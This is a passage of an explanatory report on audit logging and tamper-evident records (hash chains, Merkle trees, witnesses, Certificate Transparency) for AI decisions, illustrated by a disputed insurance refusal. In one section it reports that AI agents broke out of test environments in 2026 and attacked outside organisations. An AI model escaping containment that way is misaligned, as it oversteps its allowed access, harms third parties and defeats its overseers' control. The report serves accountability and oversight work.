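A further duty could still be useful even though the Act already allows fines for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. Those fines deter only a company that expects to be caught, and a regulator who receives an edited database export will often have nothing to compare it with.

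Two other regulators have long required something similar, without prescribing a particular hash function. In 1997, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring brokers that store records electronically to use a format that nobody can rewrite or erase. In 2022 it also allowed systems with an audit trail from which the original can be recreated after any change. The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, also from 1997, require time-stamped audit trails in which a change does not hide the earlier entry.

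There are serious objections to requiring such records. A company can protect a false entry as well as a true one, and a judge who sees a valid signature may trust the contents too much. A badly drafted duty could achieve nothing if it let an insurer hold both the signing key and the only copy of the log, because the insurer could still rewrite it. A permanent log may also conflict with the right to have personal data erased (see the section on giving auditors access). Smaller companies would face another compliance cost, even though legislators amended the Act partly to reduce such burdens.

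These objections are strongest against a law that names a technique. A law could instead require that someone outside the company be able to detect later changes and missing entries, at first only for systems that decide about benefits, jobs or liberty. Publishing one hash a day for the whole log would meet much of this requirement at very little cost. Under the EU's rules on electronic identification, a timestamp from an approved supplier already carries a legal presumption that the date is accurate and the data unchanged. Companies might buy such timestamps voluntarily if courts began to doubt logs without them, which would be a gentler option than a new legal duty.

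### What investigators asked Anthropic and OpenAI

Records are also useful when nobody outside the company knows exactly what happened. In the summer of 2026, *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software, left two companies' test environments and broke into outside organisations. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

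The European Commission began with talks and voluntary documents, then in August sent its first formal requests under the Act to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, named the topics as security, external evaluation, and the monitoring of how models are used (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Constantin also cites a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office had found the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient.

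*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked the two companies for more detail on the breaches and whether any organisation based in the EU had been hit. The Commission was still assessing their replies in early December. Formal proceedings could begin that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

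These requests rest on the rules for general-purpose models, not on Article 12. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can demand information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. Developers of the most powerful models must also track, document and report serious incidents. Some lawyers doubt that any of these rules cover the two breaches, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research.

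A company can answer "yes" to the question about EU organisations with one log entry that shows the agent entering a European server, but to answer "no" it needs good reason to believe that its log contains every connection the agent made. An agent that could break out of its environment might also have been able to reach the log, so a copy on a separate machine would be better evidence.

The 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. This power covers systems built on a model made by the same developer or another company in its group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. There are exceptions, including for certain financial institutions. An insurer that uses another company's model to process claims remains under national supervision. An American court's order to preserve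 ChatGPT logs showed that such orders can conflict with users' privacy.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency was looking into possible violations of that law and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). The agency was using its power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. In a deception case, investigators compare a company's promises with its conduct. A published policy shows what the company promised, but investigators need records from particular occasions to find out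 whether a safeguard worked as described.

### Machine records in American courts

A court has to decide whether a record is authentic, meaning that it is what the party presenting it claims, and whether its contents are reliable. Since December 2017, two federal rules have made authenticity easier to prove. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify that an electronic system produced the record and that it gives accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which a qualified person usually checks by comparing the copy's hash with the original's. Neither rule normally requires that person to appear in court, but the other side must receive notice and can object.

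Suppose the insurer copies its claims file in November and certifies that the hashes match. The court can then be confident that it has the file as it was on the insurer's server in November. But if someone removed the plumber's report in October, the hashes would still match. Only a hash from March, preferably one kept by the claimant or another outsider, would reveal the change.

To address concerns about reliability, a proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert evidence to AI output presented without an expert. When an expert witness relies on an AI system, the court already examines the method under the ordinary rule for expert evidence. A party might avoid that examination by presenting the output alone, or through an employee who only ran the system.

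The proposal has stalled. In the public comment period, which ended in February 2026, some commenters argued that there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that the problem was already arising, especially in criminal cases. The advisory committee revised the text in May but did not put it forward (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). In June the committee above it also took no action, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

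The revised draft is still a good guide to what judges may want to know. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The accompanying note advises courts to consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. It also warns that a certificate under Rule 902(13) establishes authenticity but not reliability. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find its reliability unproven, though validation studies showing a low error rate could be enough to prove it.

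How much of this would apply to the kitchen claim depends on what each party wants to prove. If the claimant presents the reply to show that the system refused her, the court needs to know only that the record is genuine. If the insurer presents the same reply to show that the damage came from a slow leak, it is using the model as an expert on plumbing. Even a perfect record of the run would not be enough for that, because it would not show that the model is any good at telling one kind of leak from another.

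The insurer might also allege that the claimant used AI to fabricate the plumber's report. The committee has drafted a rule for such allegations, 901(c), but is holding it in reserve, partly because only 15 judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfakes. Under the draft, the insurer would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the report was fabricated. The claimant would then have to show that the report was more likely than not authentic. A hash from the day of the upload would help her show that she hadn't changed the report since then, but not that it was genuine when she uploaded it.

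### The Post Office Horizon case

Although no AI was involved, British courts' presumption that computers were working properly had terrible consequences for the people who ran the country's post offices.

The Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the company that became Fujitsu Services, in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster cover it. More than 900 people were prosecuted using Horizon data, most of them by the Post Office itself. Seema Misra was pregnant when a court sent her to prison in 2010 for stealing £74,000 that she had not taken. Sir Wyn Williams, who led the public inquiry, reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

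Until 2000, a party that relied on a computer record in an English criminal case had to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement in 1997. It argued that the rule was hard to satisfy as computers became more complex, and that a party might depend on a machine that someone else controlled. Parliament abolished the requirement, and courts returned to the presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

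A sub-postmaster therefore had to find evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical data and the lists of known errors. Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more disclosure. In 2019, after hundreds of sub-postmasters sued, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

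Tamper-evident logs could have exposed the remote changes, provided Fujitsu could not bypass them. But if a bug recorded a payment twice, the log would have preserved the false figure. To discover the bug, the defence needed the error lists and the underlying transaction data. The old rule might not have saved the sub-postmasters either, because the prosecution could usually satisfy it with a certificate, and the Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was robust.

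Marshall, Christie and colleagues (2021) therefore concentrate on disclosure in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence*. They propose that a party relying on a computer record should first hand over standard documents, such as lists of known errors, records of changes to the system and security audits. If these raise doubts, that party would have to prove the record is reliable. In January 2025, the British government asked for evidence on reforming the presumption.

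The presumption is even harder to defend for a language model. With random sampling, a system that is working properly may refuse a claim on one run and pay it on the next, so showing that it was working properly does not show that the refusal was right. Disclosing known faults would help but would not be enough, because a fault may affect only some requests, as Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 did. A person who received a refusal at the time could use the company's account of the fault to challenge the refusal, but she would need a record of which server handled her request to know whether the fault had affected her.

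## What a log entry has to capture

The insurer's software logs the kitchen claim in March, when nobody expects a dispute, and anything it leaves out will probably be gone by November. An entry with only a claim number, a date and the word "refused" would let the insurer count its refusals, but it would not help anyone find out whether the plumber's report reached the model.

### The fields of one entry

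A complete entry needs about a dozen fields. Without any one of them, at least one question in the dispute becomes unanswerable.

| Field | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Exact input, byte for byte | Did the plumber's report reach the system, and in which version? |
| System prompt | Did the insurer's own instructions push the model towards refusing? |
| Retrieved documents | Did the model see the right policy wording? |
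| Conversation history | Did the model rely on something from an earlier exchange? |
| Model and weight identifier | Did the approved model make the decision? |
| Number format | Did the provider run a compressed version of the approved weights? |
| Software version | Did a known bug affect this request? |
| Sampling settings and seed | Was the refusal an unlucky draw? |
| Output | Does the refusal letter match what the model returned? |
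| Filters applied | Did other software block, change or replace any text? |
| Time | Which came first, the report or the decision? |
| Human review | Did anyone at the insurer consider the claim? |

The exact input is hard to record because it changes form on the way to the model. After the claimant uploads a PDF, the insurer's software extracts the text and puts it into a request. The provider's software then adds its own markers and converts everything into tokens. If the extraction lost the page with the date of the burst, someone checking a stored copy of the PDF could wrongly conclude that the model had received the date. The insurer therefore needs to keep both the original file and the request it sent. Only the provider can keep the tokens, which are the one place where a faulty prompt template would show.

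Many systems also search a document store and add the most relevant passages to the prompt. The log has to identify the exact version of each document, because the insurer may revise the text and keep the title. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a logging library that can store a hash of each source document. The hash identifies the document's exact bytes even when the document is too confidential to copy into the log. Somebody still has to keep the document, since nobody can recreate a file from its hash.

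Conversation history can also be lost when it is stored on the provider's servers, as some services do so that the customer need not resend it each time. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that for one such feature, "message threads", the company holds a thread's conversation and system prompt only in memory and deletes them within an hour of the last use. An insurer that logged only its requests could be left with a reference to deleted text.

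The insurer can't fill in most of the fields about the model by itself. A name identifies the weights only if the provider never reuses it, and providers make some names point to whatever version is newest. A hash of the weights would be unambiguous, but for a closed model only the provider can compute it. Providers can also store weights as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones to save memory, which changes the logits slightly and sometimes the answer. Unless the provider reports which weights, number format and software version it used for each reply, the insurer's entry will lack the information the regulator needs to check whether a cheaper model was used. Even with that report, the insurer has to trust that the provider's values are correct.

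The insurer chooses some sampling settings and the provider fills in the rest, so an entry should record all the values used in the run. Otherwise, a new default temperature could change the system's behaviour without appearing in the insurer's files. Recording the seed also helps with rerunning the claim later.

To show whether the report arrived before the decision, the entry needs the times of the upload, the start of the run and the reply, all taken from synchronized clocks. If the upload server's clock is two minutes ahead of the claims system's, a report that arrived a minute before the decision will appear to have arrived a minute after it.

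### A short example

The entry below would cover the refusal. The hashes are invented and shortened. The documents themselves are in a separate store with stricter access controls.

```
{
  "entry": "K-20417-01",
  "encoding": "claims-log-v2",
  "upload_received": "2026-03-09T10:02:51Z",
  "run_started":     "2026-03-09T10:14:07Z",
  "reply_received":  "2026-03-09T10:14:19Z",
  "input": [
    {"file": "claim-form.pdf",     "sha256": "7be1..."},
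    {"file": "plumber-report.pdf", "sha256": "c09a..."}
  ],
  "system_prompt": {"version": "claims-14", "sha256": "51fd..."},
  "retrieved": [
    {"doc": "policy-wording", "part": "4.2", "sha256": "e8a3..."}
  ],
  "history": [],
  "request_sent": "sha256:20d7...",
  "model": {"name": "example-large-2026-01", "weights": "a44c...",
            "format": "bf16", "server": "3.8.1"},
  "sampling": {"temperature": "0.7", "top_p": "0.95", "seed": "88213"},
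  "output": "sha256:f61b...",
  "filters": [{"name": "personal-data", "action": "none"}]
}
{
  "entry": "K-20417-02",
  "encoding": "claims-log-v2",
  "about": "K-20417-01",
  "time": "2026-03-10T08:31:40Z",
  "reviewer": "adjuster-31",
  "opened": ["model-reply"],
  "action": "approved unchanged"
}
```

The human review has its own entry because it happened a day later, and a log is easier to protect if nobody changes a finished entry. The "about" field links the two. The claimant's lawyer would want the second entry as much as the first, since it shows that an adjuster approved the refusal without opening the plumber's report.

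### Why the same request can hash differently

The example uses JSON, a common text format for named values. JSON allows the same data to be written in several ways, each with a different hash. Software may write the fields in a different order, add a space after a colon, or turn 0.7 into 0.70. The é in a claimant's name can be one character or a plain e followed by a separate accent, which look identical on screen but are stored as different bytes.

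If the insurer stores its entries in a database and rebuilds the JSON in November, the database may return the fields in a different order. The hash then won't match the one from March. An insurer that changed nothing will look as if it had tampered with the file, and one that did tamper can blame the mismatch on formatting.

The opposite mistake gives different data the same hash. If a program joins fields with nothing between them, claim 12 for 3400 euros and claim 123 for 400 euros both become "123400". Putting each field's length in front of it prevents this, because the first claim becomes "2:12 4:3400" and the second "3:123 3:400".

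A *canonical encoding* is a set of rules that gives each record exactly one sequence of bytes. The rules fix the field order, number format and text encoding, and mark where each field ends, using either length prefixes or punctuation, as JSON does. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published set of such rules, sorts field names, standardises numbers and removes optional spaces. The entry should name the rules it follows, as the "encoding" field in the example does, so that a verifier can apply them years later.

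These rules should not apply to any text that the model read. The two spellings of é may become different tokens, so a program that converts them to one form before storage removes a difference that could have affected the answer. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), a paper on records of AI agents' actions, sensibly describes software that hashes a tool's input parameters as canonical JSON but hashes the tool's output in its raw form.

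### Agents and their tools

Suppose the insurer replaces its single request with an agent that can search the policy database, query a weather service, email the plumber and schedule payments. The refusal now comes after perhaps thirty steps, and the mistake may be in the fourth. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) defines an action as any discrete step, such as a tool call, an approval, a delegation to another agent or a change to an outside system. It argues that harm comes from a sequence of actions, so a log must preserve their order and show which actions led to others.

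Each tool call therefore needs its own entry with the tool's name and version, the exact arguments, the raw reply or error, the time, and a link to the model output that requested the call. Nakrani's library builds such links into every event, so a reviewer can trace a decision back to the model run that produced it, the search that supplied the run's context, and the documents that search drew on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that these links take more resources to record and query at scale than any other part of an agent's log.

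The entry also needs to record the agent's permissions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats them as a separate item that the agent's identity cannot replace. If the claims agent cancelled a policy in March, nobody can tell from its name in November whether it was allowed to, because an administrator may have changed its access since. When one agent passes authority to another, *Authorization Architectures* recommends recording the whole chain of delegation as it stood at the time of the call.

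*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a working system in which a separate service checks every tool call against the organisation's written policy and allows it, denies it or asks a human to approve it. For each decision, the service records the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that matches the request to its record. It records denied calls too, so an investigator can see what the agent tried to do.

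*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and asks developers to log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. It also says that when agents from several companies work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

### When a tool's reply is false

Suppose the claims agent queries the weather service to check whether there was a frost on the night the pipe burst. The service looks up the wrong town and returns data showing that the temperature never fell below 4 °C. From this, the model infers that the pipe cannot have frozen and concludes that the damage came from a slow leak.

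A perfect proof of the model's computation would confirm that the approved model produced this refusal from this reply. It would show nothing about the frost, because the reply was an input, and such a proof takes inputs as given. The claimant would need separate evidence on whether the service sent that reply and whether the reply was true.

In *Tool Receipts*, the ordinary software that carries out the agent's tool calls signs a receipt for each one. The language model cannot read the signing key, so a verifier can detect a call that the model invented. In the paper's example, a receipt for an email search, the signature covers the tool's name, the time and the hashes of the input and output. It does not cover the field recording that the search found three messages, so a careful verifier would recount them from the stored output. The signature is an HMAC, which means the same secret key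 creates and checks it. The agent's operator holds that key and could forge any receipt.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) finds the same weakness in other schemes. In Agent Receipts, an open specification by Otto Jongerius, the agent's own platform signs the receipts. *Notarized Agents* proposes that the party receiving the call attest to it instead. The weather service would then sign a record of the question it received, and if the insurer's log named a different town, the two records would not match.

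How much a counterparty's record proves depends on what the record is about. A bank's record that a payment arrived is nearly the same as the payment arriving. The weather service's record shows only what the service reported, so readings from a second weather station would be better evidence of a frost. A counterparty can also have reasons to lie. If the agent asked the plumber's office for the date of the repair, the office might want to give a date that would get its customer paid.

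### An audit trail for the whole system

A verifier needs to know about some events that happened months before the refusal. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single record that covers the choice of a model, testing, deployment and incidents in use.

Software records most events. During development, these include the start of a training run, its evaluations and the saved model. In deployment, they include each release and each change to the prompt template, sampling settings or tools. In operation, they include requests, responses, triggered filters, signs that the system's behaviour is drifting, and incidents. People add approvals, waivers of normal safeguards, and attestations (signed-off statements about matters such as licensing). Each of these entries includes the responsible person, the reasons and the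 scope of the decision.

The architecture has three layers. In the *capture* layer, small pieces of code attached to existing tools send out events. The *store* layer adds these events to a log in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, so later changes are detectable. The *use* layer lets an auditor check those hashes, filter events by model or deployment, and export a selection as evidence. Every event has the same eleven basic fields and can also carry a signature. An industry can add stricter rules, such as requiring an approval before any release.

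One example is a bank whose assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The audit trail would show the model version, prompt template and settings in force that day and who had approved them. The bank would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got that advice. Another example is a hospital system that drafts notes for doctors. Investigators would want to know how often the doctors accepted its suggestions with hardly any edits. An insurer should also check how often its adjusters accept an AI system's suggestions this way.

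As implemented, the trail would record little about a single refusal. The sample program, a small Python library, logs hashes of each request and response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview of the text. An auditor could confirm that a file matched the March request if someone had kept the file. To find the prompt template and settings, the auditor would look for the last change logged before the refusal. If someone had made an emergency fix without logging it, the answer would be wrong for every later request. Including a hash of the current configuration in each entry would remove that risk and add only a few bytes.

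Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the trail establishes the order of events but not what caused what, and that a busy system can generate millions of records. They also want logs to minimise personal content and prefer metadata to raw text. That is sensible for routine monitoring, but the kitchen dispute is about raw text. They propose linking the shared trail to fuller internal logs under stricter access, so the evidence in an individual dispute depends on logs outside the design.

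### The short list for automated cars

UN Regulation 157, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), already requires cars that steer themselves in a motorway lane to carry a recorder. Under the version in force since January 2023, the recorder must make an entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, overrides the driver's input, begins to bring the car to a safe stop, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. It must also record some lane changes.

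Each entry contains the event, the reason for it, the date and the time to within a second, and the software version must be identifiable. There are eight possible reasons for asking the driver to take over, from a planned event to an unbuckled seat belt. If two events share a timestamp, the record must show which came first. The data must survive a crash and be protected against manipulation. The listed contents do not include camera images or steering commands.

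The list can be this short because everyone knows the main question after a crash will be whether the driver or the system was in control. An insurer could keep a similar list of when a model made a decision, an adjuster took over or a filter was triggered. That list would show whether a human took part in the refusal, but not whether the model's input included the plumber's report.

The regulation also requires entries for most lane changes only if an event such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre follows within 30 seconds. An insurer can't save storage that way, because the complaint that makes an entry necessary arrives eight months later.

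An automated driving system may switch on only if its recorder is working, and if the recorder fails during a journey, the system must normally ask the driver to take over at once. This rule would transfer well to other AI systems, but Article 12 of the EU's AI Act does not require a system to stop when it can't record events.

### What hosted services log by default

By default, the big cloud platforms don't give customers a log of their prompts and replies. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, leaves this logging off until the customer turns it on, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Each entry then holds the time, the caller's identity, a model identifier, the request and the response. It has no separate fields for a hash of the weights, the number format or the serving software.

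Bedrock's log also has gaps that an insurer could easily miss. It covers only calls made through bedrock-runtime, one of the service's addresses. Text over 100 kilobytes goes into a separate file in Amazon's S3 storage, and attached images and documents are saved only in S3. An insurer that sent its logs only to CloudWatch, the other place Bedrock can send them, could have an entry for the refusal but not the plumber's PDF.

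Google Cloud also leaves it to customers to set up logging of requests and responses for Gemini and some other models on its platform. To save on storage, they can log only a fraction of requests. At a sampling rate of 0.1, any particular refusal has a 90 per cent chance of being missing from the log. The platform does not record a request and response that together exceed 10 megabytes. For Gemini models, the model version field often contains only "default".

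Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* explains that the service does not collect or store detailed logs until the customer creates a setting for them. A company can also route its calls through a *gateway*, a server between its own programs and the model. Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs* describes a gateway that records token counts and the model's name, plus prompts and replies if the administrator enables them. The gateway splits long messages into numbered pieces of 32 kilobytes, and no message may exceed 2 megabytes.

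Companies that sell direct access to their own models may keep copies of conversations for their own purposes. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. One of its main interfaces also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer opts out. Anthropic does not retain conversations by default, except for those with its most capable models, for which it requires 30 days of retention. If its automated systems flag a conversation, it may keep the content for up to two years.

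Providers disagree about how much data they need to keep. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for misuse across many requests without showing the company the text, while Anthropic argued that it had to retain data for 30 days to detect such misuse, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. Neither policy would help the kitchen claimant, because even a 30-day copy of her March refusal would normally be gone before May. The insurer therefore has to turn on its own logging in advance and keep the logs.

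### Entries that are false or missing from the start

A log entry can be wrong from the moment the software writes it. The program might copy the list of attachments from the claim form instead of from the request it sent, or log the request before a later step shortens it. It might crash after the reply arrives but before the entry is complete. The insurer could also have told its programmers to leave certain documents out of the log.

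Cryptography applied later can't repair this, because hashes and signatures protect whatever the software wrote, true or false. Nakrani explicitly assumes that the software recorded events honestly. He tested his library by editing, deleting, reordering and inserting entries in 2,000 trials, and it detected every change. But each trial altered a log that was already complete, so the library would not have detected an entry that omitted the plumber's report in March when it was first written.

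Missing entries have partial remedies. The software can write one entry before it calls the model and another when the reply arrives, so that a crash leaves a request without a matching response. The separate request and response events of Ojewale and colleagues make this possible. A stricter rule is to *fail closed*, which means the system doesn't act if it cannot write the record. *No Decision Without a Record* applies this idea to agents, much as the car regulation does to driving. Under this rule, a broken log stops the work. An insurer can probably tolerate a refusal that arrives an hour late, but a hospital may not want its alarms delayed by a database failure.

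Detecting a false entry takes a second record, preferably from someone with different interests. Records can be made in four places. The insurer's application can record the original upload, the retrieved documents and the human review, but not what happens at the provider. A gateway can record every call that passes through it, whichever program made it, but not calls that go around it or anything the application dropped before making the call. The insurer usually owns both the gateway and the accounts that receive Bedrock's logs, so these records guard against a careless programmer better than against a dishonest company. The provider can record the tokens, weights, settings and seed, but it never receives the claimant's original files. The claimant can record what she sent and what answer she got.

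A verifier with several of these records can often locate the fault. If the application's entry contains the hash of the plumber's report but the gateway's copy of the request lacks the report's text, the insurer's software dropped the report. If the text is in the request but not in the provider's tokens, the provider lost it. If only the claimant has the hash, she may have uploaded the report in March to a system that failed to log it, or she may have computed the hash in November. A receipt from the insurer on the day of the upload would have shown which happened.

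## Making a log tamper-evident

Suppose the insurer's software wrote a true and complete entry for the kitchen claim on 9 March, including the hash of the plumber's report. In November, after the complaint arrives, an employee deletes the line that names the report. A tamper-evident log would let the claimant's lawyer detect that deletion without trusting the insurer.

### Chaining the entries

The simplest construction is a *hash chain*. Next to each entry, the software stores a hash that covers both the entry and the hash before it:

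h(i) = H(entry(i), h(i−1))

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. If the refusal is entry 500, then h(500) and every later hash depend on it. If an employee edits entry 500, h(500) no longer matches it. If he corrects h(500), h(501) becomes wrong, and so on to the end of the log. A verifier recomputes the chain from the beginning, and the first mismatch shows where the chain breaks.

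AuditWeave, the logging library by Nakrani, works this way and also includes each entry's position in its hash. Its perfect score in the tampering tests follows from this design, so the tests mainly confirm that the code implements it correctly. Inserting a forged entry is the subtlest of the attacks. The forger can give the new entry the correct predecessor hash, but the genuine entry it displaces now follows the wrong entry, and every later position number is off by one.

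The protection adds very little time. On one processor core, Nakrani's library took 22.42 microseconds to record an event, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add it to an ordinary list. But the model took twelve seconds to produce the refusal in the example entry, about half a million times as long as logging it. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

A chain alone can't reveal that someone has cut off its newest entries, because the shorter chain is still valid. It also can't stop the log's keeper from rebuilding the chain. The insurer has the entries and the software, so it can edit entry 500 and recompute every hash that follows. At the recording speed Nakrani measured for a log of 100,000 events, rebuilding the whole log would take about four seconds. The new chain would pass every check. Nakrani acknowledges this weakness and leaves the remedy, placing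 the latest hash outside the keeper's control, to future work.

### Giving the latest hash to an outsider

The newest hash depends on every earlier entry, so an outsider who holds that one 32-byte value can detect a change to any of them. If the log had 900 entries on the evening of 9 March and the insurer sent h(900) to the regulator, a chain rebuilt in November with any of those entries changed would produce a different h(900), which the insurer would have to explain.

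The outsider can also be a *timestamping authority*, a company that signs the hash together with the current time. The authority doesn't need to see the entries. Its signature shows that the log existed in that form by that time, but the entries could be older. If an entry must be provably no older than its date, it has to include something nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number the regulator published that morning.

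A dishonest authority could backdate a timestamp for a good customer. Publishing the hash widely reduces the need to trust one company. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking timestamps with hashes in 1991. They later co-founded a firm that began printing a weekly hash in the classified ads of the *New York Times* in 1995. A forger who wanted to change a published hash would have to replace the copies of the newspaper in libraries.

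The less often the keeper publishes a hash, the longer it has to cheat. If the insurer publishes one hash a day, at midnight, it could alter the 10:14 entry undetected at any time before then. This hardly matters for the kitchen claim, because on 9 March nobody expected a dispute. But a hospital that discovers a fatal mistake at noon has a motive to change the log that afternoon, so hospitals should publish every few minutes.

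### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward for the claimant. To check that her entry is one of those behind h(900), she needs all 400 entries after it, most of them about other people's claims. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. With eight entries, it looks like this:

```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
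     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is H(h3, h4), h1234 is H(h12, h34), and the root is H(h1234, h5678). The insurer publishes or timestamps only the root.

Suppose the refusal is entry 3. The insurer gives the claimant her entry and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. She then does the following.

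1. She hashes her entry to get h3.
2. She combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. She combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. She combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the published root.

If the two match, her entry is in the log. To pass this check with a different entry, the insurer would need two inputs with the same hash. Real systems also put one marker in front of entries and another in front of pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can present a pair as an entry. In Microsoft's service for logging signed software, a verifier follows the same steps and then checks the service's signature on the root.

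Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes.

The regulator may have received a root in March and want to know in November whether the insurer has only added entries since. A *consistency proof* lets it check this. Suppose the log had six entries in March and has eight now. The March root was H(h1234, h56), and the current root is H(h1234, H(h56, h78)). The insurer supplies h1234, h56 and h78, and the regulator recomputes both roots from them. If the insurer had edited entry 3 after March, h1234 would have changed, and no single value of h1234 would give both roots. The regulator has to keep only the March root and the number of entries, and never has to read a claim.

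### When different people see different logs

The insurer could still keep two logs, giving the claimant the root of one that contains the plumber's report and the regulator the root of one that omits it. Each log is internally consistent, so every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds. This is called a *split view*, the same trick as showing an auditor one model and customers another.

The claimant and the regulator could expose a split view by comparing the roots they hold for the same number of entries. Most people will never do that, so some systems use *witnesses*, independent organisations that each remember the last root they saw from a log. When the log grows, a witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. The claimant's software then rejects any root that too few witnesses have signed.

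Suppose there are n witnesses and a root needs signatures from k of them. To maintain two conflicting logs, the insurer needs k signatures for each, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never signs both, so with five witnesses and a threshold of four, the insurer would have to corrupt three. With a threshold of three, corrupting one would be enough, and with a threshold of two, the insurer might not have to corrupt anyone.

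For an insurer's log, the witnesses could be the regulator, a consumer group, an auditing firm and two competing insurers. They would see only hashes, so customers' claims would stay private, even from the competitors. But the witnesses couldn't notice a false entry, so someone who knows the facts would still have to read the log.

### Certificate Transparency

The web has used logs of this kind for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank, it has to check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. A company called a *certificate authority* vouches for this by signing a certificate that contains the bank's web address and key. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for almost any address. In 2011, intruders broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued themselves certificates for sites they didn't own, including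 Google's.

Google engineers responded with *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs in which every certificate should appear. Google started the first log in March 2013. Before an authority issues a certificate, it usually sends a preliminary version to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, currently 24 hours, and the authority puts these promises into the final certificate. Chrome, Safari and Firefox now reject public certificates without enough promises. Chrome and Safari require two, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days.

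The logs use Merkle trees, so anyone can request inclusion and consistency proofs. Some monitoring programs check that the logs behave correctly. Others search new entries for particular addresses and email a website's owner when a new certificate for the site appears. Owners know which certificates they requested, so they can recognise a false one.

In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for its own address that it had never requested. Symantec, a certificate authority, had issued it during a test. Further searches showed that Symantec had issued 187 certificates in total without the address owners' knowledge. Chrome then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, almost two years before it required this of every authority.

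A later case shows the limits of public logs. Starting in February 2024, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the American company Cloudflare. The certificates were in public logs, and Cloudflare runs a log itself and sells a monitoring service, but the company learned of the problem only in September 2025.

An insurer's log could use much of this system's design. The claimant could check the log as a website's owner does, because she knows what she sent and what answer she received. Her claim is private, so the public part of the log would have to contain only commitments, and she alone would receive the data needed to recognise hers. But the insurer would have less reason to log its decisions. Certificate authorities log the certificates they issue because browsers make unlogged ones nearly useless, whereas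 an insurer's refusal to pay takes effect even if it isn't logged.

### Entries that never reach the log

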